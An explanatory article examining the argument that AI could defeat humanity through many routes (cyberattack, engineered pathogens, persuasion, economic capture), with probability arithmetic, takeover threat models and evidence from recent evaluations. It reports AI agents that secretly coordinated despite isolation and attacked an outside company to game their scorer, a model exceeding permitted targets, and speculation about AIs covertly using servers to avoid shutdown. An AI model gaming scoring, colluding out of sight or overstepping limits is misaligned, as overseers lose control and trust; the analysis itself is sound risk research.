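# The many-routes argument that AI could defeat humanity, and the role of concrete attack stories

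## What it means to say AI could defeat humanity

Many people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat humanity if it tried. This claim, the ability claim, leaves open whether an AI would try. Its defenders usually argue that an AI would have many possible ways to succeed. A hostile AI might use computer networks, spread disease, or persuade people to help it, and only one of these would need to work. Some defenders also tell a story of how the defeat could happen, with a particular AI, a particular weapon and an ending. People disagree about whether the argument from many routes is sound and whether the stories strengthen it, partly because "defeat" can mean several different things.

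### Ability and motive

Whether AI could defeat humanity is a separate question from whether it would try. Holden Karnofsky takes up the first question in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that have human-like skill in research and planning and that join together to overthrow humanity, and then he considers what would happen. He leaves the question of why AI systems would have this aim to other essays.

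Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone. The term doesn't cover mass unemployment, propaganda or a less well-informed public, though he considers these real concerns.

The device is useful because it keeps an argument about motives from displacing the argument about power. But the premise also says that the AI systems coordinate with one another, and Karnofsky relies on this to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would each have their own AI, so no one system could bring down civilisation. Coordinating across rival organisations without people stopping them would take ability as well as willingness, so a reader who grants the whole premise has already granted part of the claim about ability.

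The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI will do something because it could. LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* takes its title from the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave this mistake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because somebody would have to want them. Yudkowsky applies the point to both fears and hopes. "AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build it" needs the further premise that the AI would choose to do so, and "AI could cure diseases, so we should build it" needs the premise that the AI would choose to cure them.

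Karnofsky does not commit this fallacy, although he thinks that anyone who accepts the ability claim should already worry, before any analysis of what an AI would want. His argument is about the burden of proof. Very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and if people are about to build one, he thinks they should ask why it would *not* be dangerous. That is a reasonable demand to make of a builder, but it implies no particular probability of an attack. A reader can fully accept the ability claim and still think an attack very unlikely.

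*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity, meaning that its goals conflict with ours, and able to overpower it. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that misalignment gets too much of the attention. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the basic danger comes from the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer and from lower barriers to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a "rogue" AI implausible. If he is right, the claim that AI could overpower humanity matters even if no AI ever forms a hostile aim of its own, because a person could supply one.

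### Extinction, loss of control and survivable catastrophe

Discussions of AI and disaster often conflate three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is takeover, or permanent loss of control, in which AI systems gain control of the most important decisions against human wishes and humans cannot reverse this. People might live on for a very long time after a takeover, perhaps in comfort. The third is a catastrophe in which an enormous number of people die, but civilisation survives and the remaining people are still in control and able to rebuild.

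Karnofsky's "defeat" covers extinction and takeover but not survivable catastrophes. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, also lists human extinction and human disempowerment as separate catastrophes. It adds AI-enabled dictatorship, in which people use AI to build especially repressive and long-lived regimes. This would not be AI defeating humanity, because some humans would have won, however bad it would be for everyone else. The common phrase "existential catastrophe" is broader than any of these. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) notes that Toby Ord's examples include the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, and so uses the phrase for outcomes that some humans would survive.

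The distinctions matter because a means of attack can be enough for one outcome and fall well short of another:

- An engineered disease might kill tens of millions of people and leave the survivors in charge of their governments, armies and power stations. That is a catastrophe, with neither extinction nor takeover.
- AI systems might come to run so much of the economy that people could no longer overrule them or do without them. That is a takeover, and it need not involve a single death.
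- A weapon that killed every human being and also wrecked the machines that the attacking AI ran on would cause extinction, and nobody, human or artificial, would be in control afterwards.

So evidence that AI could help cause a terrible epidemic is not yet evidence that AI could defeat humanity. Likewise, showing that no disease could reach every last person gives a reason to doubt extinction by disease, but little reason to doubt takeover.

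One outcome can also lead to another. For example, Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes how a catastrophe that humanity survives could weaken institutions and make long-term planning and cooperation harder. People might then handle the next dangerous AI project worse than the last one.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

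One term for how strong an AI would have to be is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This standard is very high, and it changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Anyone arguing that AI could defeat humanity therefore has to say what the rest of the world would have at the time, including AI of its own.

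History offers no clear example of a decisive advantage. Readers of Bostrom's book looked for one in the online reading group discussion beneath Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which they themselves were immune, and that many local rebels had joined them. A later commenter accepted the point about rebels but argued that an AI could have human allies too, and that its takeover might look from the outside like a war between human factions. The group also considered the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it. These arguments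 among amateurs about how events could have gone otherwise settle nothing, but they show how hard it is to tell, even with hindsight, when an advantage is decisive.

Sotala thought that world domination was too high a threshold, so he added a lower one, a "major strategic advantage". He defined it as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk that might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and cause ten million or more deaths. One reason for the lower threshold is that an AI might act before it could win outright. If it expected a rival AI to move first, its best chance might be to act early, even with poor odds, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people.

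Sotala's examples of a major strategic advantage include both a survivable catastrophe and something close to a takeover, so a takeover may not require a decisive advantage. In the first example, a crowd of weak AI systems turn on their makers out of desperation and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the second, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems are making all the decisions. An AI's strength at a given moment is therefore not a reliable guide to the final outcome, and a long series of modest advantages might add up to a permanent loss of control.

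### Doors and chains

A route is one general kind of means by which AI might defeat humanity. Five come up again and again:

- Cyberattack means breaking into computer systems in order to steal from them, disable them or take control of what they run.
- Engineered pathogens are disease-causing organisms or viruses that somebody has altered or designed to do harm.
- Advanced nanotechnology, which is still hypothetical, would be machinery able to build things, perhaps including copies of itself, with control over individual molecules.
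- Persuasion covers every way of getting people to act as an AI would have them act, from honest argument and promises to deception and blackmail.
- Economic capture means gaining so much wealth, or so large a role in production and management, that people depend on AI systems and can no longer overrule them.

The list overlaps with Bostrom's older list of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from Katja Grace's reading group, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity correspond to routes. Technology research covers both pathogens and nanotechnology, because it is a source of weapons. Intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence) and strategizing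 would help with any of the five routes, so they are not routes themselves. By Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so being better than any single human expert would not qualify.

The number of routes matters because several routes that are each unlikely to work can together give a substantial chance that at least one does. Suppose a house has five doors, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being unlocked on a given night. The chance that all five are locked is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a burglar who tries every door will get in on about 41% of nights. This kind of argument, in which an outcome is judged likely because any one of several conditions would bring it about, is called disjunctive.

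Now consider a chain of five links, each with a nine-in-ten chance of holding under a load. The chain holds only if every link does, and the chance of that is once again about 59%, although each link taken alone looks strong. An argument with this shape is conjunctive, because the outcome needs every one of several conditions to hold. Each extra door helps the burglar, and each extra link weakens the chain. (Both sums assume that the doors and the links have nothing to do with one another. An owner who checks every lock before going to bed, or who forgets them all after a late party, spoils the arithmetic.)

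The many-routes argument holds that humanity would have to block every route to defeat, while an AI would need only one to succeed. Sotala describes the pattern as "A or B or C could happen", with any one of them enough for a bad result. But a route that looks like a single step may require several, all of which must succeed. An AI that tried to win by economic capture would have to make money, keep it, and turn it into power that people could not take back, while avoiding an effective response throughout. Much of the disagreement about whether AI could defeat humanity comes down to whether people focus on the number of routes or on the steps each one requires.

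A concrete attack story describes specific means and events by which AI defeats humanity. For example, a particular AI might escape from a particular company, acquire money and helpers, and then attack. A general statement such as "An AI might use cyberattacks" describes a route instead. A concrete attack story comes true only if every event in it happens.

### From Yudkowsky to Yudkowsky and Soares

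Fear of thinking machines is much older than the present argument. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it from *Frankenstein* to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines, and to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which raised the possibility of human extinction. They regard most of the thinking before 2000 as speculation. A fuller case appeared in Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft of it, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major earlier works to cite, and argued that intelligence is the foundation of human power. People defeated lions and wolves, he argued, by inventing new ways to fight, without ever matching them claw for claw. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed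 that idea into the list of superpowers and drew an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Davis pointed out that brain size had grown much more before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power, so a great increase in intelligence need not bring a great increase in power. Sotala (2018) shifted attention from one standard scenario to many possible ones, and Karnofsky (2022) argued that AI of merely human ability would suffice if there were enough copies of it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a forum post that summarises the book, the book's sixth chapter argues that AI would win and the next three explore how. The Argument's *If someone builds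 it, will everyone die?* calls that part of the book a "sci-fi parable". Lawfare's reviewer judged the central thesis unproven. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired much of the writing but, in a piece also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares.

The 2025 book makes a general case that AI would win, then tells a specific story of how it would happen. These should be examined separately. The first question is whether the existence of many routes is a sound reason to believe that AI could defeat humanity. The second is whether a specific story strengthens that belief, weakens it, or merely gives people a reason to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

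## The argument from many routes

Critics of AI takeover scenarios often object that too many things have to happen. An AI has to escape from its makers, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so quickly enough that nobody stops it, and the scenario collapses if any one of these events fails to occur. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, answered that there are several pathways, each of which could be enough by itself. For the routes by which AI might defeat humanity, the argument goes like this:

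1. Several routes exist.
2. Each route has a real chance of being enough by itself.
3. The failure of one route does not imply the failure of the rest.
4. So the chance that at least one route would be enough is high.

The conclusion is a version of the ability claim, and it doesn't strictly follow from the premises. "Several", "real" and "high" have no numbers attached, so a reader could accept the premises but assume numbers that make the conclusion false.

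### The arithmetic

Suppose that there are n routes, and that p₁ is the chance that the first would succeed if an AI tried it, p₂ the chance for the next, and so on. If the routes are independent, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Five routes with a 10% chance each give a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance that at least one succeeds, as in the example of the house with five doors. The result depends heavily on the individual chances. Five routes at 1% each give only 4.9%, and it would take 69 such routes to pass 50%. When the chances are unequal, the most likely route can account for most of the total. Routes at 30%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% give 42% together, and removing the three least likely only lowers this to 37%.

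If the same five routes, each with a 10% chance of working, are not independent, the chance that at least one works could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is 10% if the routes overlap completely, so that whenever one would work they all would, and 50% if no two could work in the same circumstances. In general, the combined chance is at least the largest single chance and at most the sum of them all. Assuming independence gives 41%, which is near the top of the 10% to 50% range, so the true figure could be further below that estimate than above it.

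An exact formula that does not assume independence multiplies the chance that the first route fails by the chance that the next fails *given that the first has failed*, and so on down the list, and then subtracts the product from 1. The formula shows a weakness in the third premise, that one failure does not imply the others. This means only that the other routes might still succeed, and the chance of that could be one in a hundred. Suppose the first route has a 10% chance of success, and that if it fails there is a 99% chance that the other four fail as well. The premise is true, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is only 10.9%. For that chance to be high, the failure of one route must leave the chances of the others roughly unchanged, which depends on how many requirements the routes share.

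### Steps inside each route

Each route is a chain of steps, so its chance of success is itself a product. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out an illustrative chain for a disaster that ends in a permanent loss. A hazard involving AI must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread widely, and attempts to intervene must fail. This must lead to a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and people must then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Sienicki and Sienicki write that each step requires its own argument, and that evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the whole chain.

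In their chain for a gradual loss of control, people hand over authority to AI systems, lose influence over time, and finally have no realistic way to get it back. Here too, the early steps do not guarantee the last one, because people who delegate a decision may keep the right to overrule or replace the system making it.

Even with many routes, the chance that at least one works depends heavily on how many steps each route has, because the probabilities of the steps within a route multiply. Suppose that each of five independent routes has four steps, and that each step has an even chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. Each route then has a 1 in 16 chance, and the chance that at least one works is 28%. If everyone overlooked a fifth step in each route, also with an even chance, the total falls to 15%.

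Sienicki and Sienicki decline to calculate a total and leave the function that would combine their pathways as a placeholder, because the pathways overlap and can affect one another. These pathways are the ways trouble might start, such as misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. Competition may weaken safeguards, for example, and somebody may misuse an AI that also acts on its own. The routes in the present argument are means of attack rather than causes of trouble, but adding them up raises the same problem of overlap.

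### Crucial capabilities

In his later work, Sotala conceded part of the critics' case. Much of the discussion had focused on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agreed that a story this specific has many "burdensome details", each of which makes the whole less likely. It also distracts people from other ways things could go wrong.

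Sotala's main remedy was to stop assuming that the AI would be superintelligent. A superintelligence would be dangerous because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, but an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala called them "crucial capabilities" and focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, adding that others no doubt exist. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the resulting book chapter, argues that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, and full superintelligence.

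This answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can be superintelligent in general. An AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that matter. But it also makes the danger harder to define. Sotala notes that the skill an AI would need for a biological attack depends on how well the world can defend against one. He also points out that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, though that example shows the importance of position more than skill.

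Sotala then sorted the alternatives under several headings, of which three do most of the work:

- **Capability.** An AI might improve very rapidly by itself, a group of AIs might do so together, one might acquire a crucial capability, or power might shift to AI systems gradually.
- **Autonomy.** An AI might escape. Its owners might release it on purpose, whether for profit, for criminal ends, on ethical grounds, out of desperation or because they believe it is safe. Or it might stay confined but be in charge in practice, because its advice has always been right and nobody dares to ignore it.
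- **Number.** There might be one AI or many.

The familiar story of a lone superintelligence combines rapid improvement, escape and a single AI. Another of Sotala's examples combines a crucial capability, confinement and a single AI. In it, Google follows an AI adviser's strategic recommendations until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code the adviser wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. The main options under the three headings give 4 × 3 × 2, or 24, combinations. That number means little in itself, because dividing the options more finely could double it without making the world more dangerous.

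A made-up case shows how far the scheme answers the charge of burdensome details. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, that each could come about in three independent ways, and that each way has a 30% chance. A story that picks one way for each condition has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But the chance that a given condition comes about in at least one way is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the chance that all three do is 28%. The critic is right that the story is improbable, but that doesn't make the catastrophe improbable. The catastrophe is still much less likely than any single condition, because it requires all three, even when each has several ways to come about.

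### Superpowers and numbers

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives two versions of the case that AI could defeat humanity. The version he calls "standard" relies on AI having what Bostrom calls superpowers, such as hacking and social manipulation. If an AI had these, almost any route would have a good chance of working, so the argument would hardly need a list of them. The most obvious objection is that AI might not have these superpowers.

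Karnofsky offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that AI will ever be vastly more intelligent than people. He supposes that each AI is only about as capable as a human working remotely at a computer, and argues that AIs could still win because there would be so many of them. He based his 2022 estimate of their number on the fact that training an AI usually takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever had enough computers to train the first human-level AI could therefore use them to run a great many copies.

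Karnofsky took his figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fitted an arrival date of around 2036. Training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky calculated that this would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the size of the world's working-age population.

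If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, as in Cotra's central estimate, and nothing else changed, the estimated number of copies would fall to about 30 million, although Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central assumptions throughout would raise it. He regarded the estimate as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and their population might reach billions.

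Even a large population of AIs would not by itself defeat humanity, because people could switch off the servers, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He suggests alternative ways AI systems might get around this. They might recruit human allies to obtain servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its servers for their own ends. If people deliberately ran very few AI systems, he adds, a single AI would have a great deal of computing power to expand into and little competition for it. He describes all of this as speculative and asks readers to take it as a set of examples.

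The argument from numbers makes every route more plausible, since hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers would be available for any of them. But the routes would all depend on the same computers to run those workers, so people who managed to cut off the computers would weaken every route.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies disjunctive reasoning to the earlier question of whether AI would surpass humans. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do science and engineering would outperform humans very soon after people first built it. Such an AI might have an advantage in speed, mathematical ability, the option of adding more hardware or skill at improving that hardware, and any one of these would suffice. By contrast, AI would reach human level and stay there long enough for society to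 adapt only if several conditions all held. This is a reason to expect AI to become better than people at science, but AI would still need a route from there to defeating them.

### Ability and total risk

The word "disjunctive" also appears in arguments about the total risk from AI. That risk depends on whether AI would defeat humanity, but also on whether people will build dangerous AI, whether it will have harmful aims and whether it will act on them.

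Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that survival requires several things to go right, in reply to people who thought he believed this about catastrophe. Some leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AGI well and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right aims. The organisation must also be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure, and keep its technology from leaking. A serious failure in any of these areas could be enough for ruin. Soares called this a toy model and allowed that success in one area might make up for weakness in another.

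No item on the list addresses whether an AI with the wrong aims could overpower humanity. Soares assumes it could, so his argument cannot be used to support that claim.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, modelled the risk conjunctively. He set out six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

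| Premise, in brief | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
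| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he warned that all the numbers were unstable.

The question of whether AI could defeat humanity falls mostly under Carlsmith's premise that nearly all of humanity is disempowered. There he lists many mechanisms that could matter, including hacking, money, human labour, social influence, new technology and destructive weapons. Some of these look like routes, while others, such as secrecy and computing power, are things that several routes would need. He gives the list partly to show that an AI that seeks power will not necessarily get it.

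A disjunctive argument about ability can therefore fit inside a conjunctive argument about total risk. It can also be entirely successful there without settling much. If it persuaded Carlsmith to raise his 40% to 100%, his original total would go from about 5% to about 13%, because the other premises would be just as uncertain as before. (The 40% isn't purely a judgement about ability, either. It also reflects how far AI systems would go and how well people would respond to earlier failures.)

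### Two descriptions of one event

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about the size of the risk, not about whether it is "disjunctive" or "conjunctive". The same event can be described either way, depending on where the description starts. A burglary is conjunctive because a burglar must come, get in and leave without being caught, and preventing any one of these steps prevents the burglary. Once a burglar is standing outside, it looks disjunctive, because the house is safe only if every door holds. Soares's model starts with the burglar outside, since it assumes that humanity faces a real problem with AI's aims and is short of time. Carlsmith starts earlier and gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant AI systems by 2070.

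Carlsmith himself describes the risk in both ways. In an appendix he turns his six premises into six ways of being fine, any one of which would be enough to avoid the catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it comes out at about 95%. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne build a whole paper, *AI Survival Stories*, on a similar reversal. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

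- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does want to destroy us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have. If each had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction would be 6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 66%. The three philosophers think this puts a fair share of the burden of proof on optimists, who have to say which story they believe and why. They deliberately leave open how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, disease or economic means.

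One model can also combine both kinds of structure at different levels. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how combinations of failures could cause an accident. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. The three about power are that superintelligence is possible, somebody builds an AI that can improve itself, and containment fails. The three about conduct are that people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI fails to make them safe itself, and nothing deters it. Lower down are alternatives, such as different ways a project might build the AI. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain.

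Although the descriptions are logically compatible, they encourage different mistakes. Carlsmith discusses several that affect long conjunctive arguments. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total probability. Six premises at 90% give 53%, while twelve give 28%. People may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so set the later probabilities too low. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, because the catastrophe could happen in some other way, so he regards his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he adds that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much it requires.

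Describing a risk as a list of alternatives can hide the steps within each one and make overlapping alternatives look separate. Soares anticipated the second problem. He wrote that the things that have to go right are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one would be more likely to manage the others. So the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances, and adding problems to the list cannot push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to do everything required, the chance of survival is at least 10%. The same reasoning limits the argument from many routes. If there is a 30% chance that people could block every route, adding routes to the list cannot raise an AI's chance of winning above 70%.

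The philosopher Leonard Dung, replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, proposes using stories of destruction and stories of survival together. Someone who adds up stories of destruction will probably miss some and so underestimate the risk, while someone who adds up stories of survival will overestimate it for the same reason. His example of a neglected survival story is a world in which many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, hold each other back. He argues that adding a final category for "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. But stories of destruction give a lower bound on the risk and stories of survival give an upper bound, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

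This would also be a useful check on the ability claim, with routes to defeat on one side and ways of stopping an AI on the other. But a list of routes gives a lower bound only if the chance assigned to each route is not too high. Someone who gives engineered pathogens a 30% chance of ending human control, when the right figure is 3%, may get a total far above the true one even if they have forgotten many other routes.

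## What is known about each of the five routes

The many-routes argument works only if each route has a real chance of being enough by itself to defeat humanity. Researchers have published a good deal of evidence on this since 2025, but most of it concerns skills, such as how well AI breaks into computers or changes people's minds. Experiments can measure those skills, but they can't measure whether an AI could keep control of a country's computers while the whole country tried to take them back. A route can therefore have excellent evidence for its early steps and none for the final steps that determine whether humanity has lost.

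The evidence also concerns the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, while the ability claim is about any sufficiently capable AI, so a poor result from a current system doesn't refute the claim. Poor results still show which steps are hard, and repeated tests show whether those steps are getting easier.

### Cyberattack

An AI that set out to defeat humanity through computer networks would have to get into important systems, keep its access after people noticed, and use that access to control things that people needed and could not take back. AI systems can clearly break into computer systems, since they broke into a real company's in July 2026 without anyone asking them to.

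During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what they did. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

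Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway.

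The coordination is most relevant to the ability claim. Karnofsky assumes in his thought experiment that AI systems would work together, and in this incident hundreds of them did. One agent acted as an organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents risked their own success to run experiments whose results would help the others, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But they all worked for one company and had the same problem to solve, so the incident is little evidence that the AI systems of rival companies would work together.

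The agents' judgement was less impressive. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them attacked an outside company to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th, for reasons METR doesn't know. An AI trying to defeat humanity would have to keep its agents running. The investigation left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. One investigator, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

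OpenAI's models have since become more skilled, and in September 2026 the company rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity in its own scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. InfoQ also reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which makes an unwanted attack harder to spot in advance.

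OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of cybersecurity skill. It also describes a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging about the model's conduct, at least in that test, but it doesn't show what the model could do if it tried, and models' cybersecurity skill is increasing. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software, so the increase doesn't automatically favour attackers.

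An AI that breaks into computer systems is still far from lasting control. People who discover an intrusion can disconnect machines, restore them from copies and, at worst, replace them, and they can call on capable AI systems of their own. This ability to recover is the strongest obstacle to the route, and no AI has overcome it on the scale of a country. The obstacle could weaken over time as people hand over more functions to connected machines, which gives intruders more to control and leaves people with more systems they can't easily switch off.

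Cyberattacks alone might cause a catastrophe that civilisation survives. To take over, an AI would probably need to combine them with another route, because it would have to turn access to machines into power over the people who can unplug them. Cyberattacks seem more useful for getting money, information and computing power while the AI also tries another route.

### Engineered pathogens

The best evidence on pathogens comes from trials that compare people with and without AI. Trials done on a computer have had very different results from trials done in a laboratory.

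Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "uplift" is the improvement it gives users.) The participants answered questions from eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the eight sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

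*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory of whether AI helps novices with biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five practical tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed it. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

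With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could detect only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further into each one. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the best guess, and a large one is unlikely. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off during the trial, so blocked answers can't explain the result. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have.

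Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, while others thought that the AI hadn't been good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that this, rather than a lack of manual skill, may explain part of the poor result. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit, but the study only reviewed old transcripts and did not test this in the laboratory.

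In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. That benefit is nearly double the top of the range that Hong and colleagues found for the 2025 models, and an outbreak is a much smaller event than the defeat of humanity.

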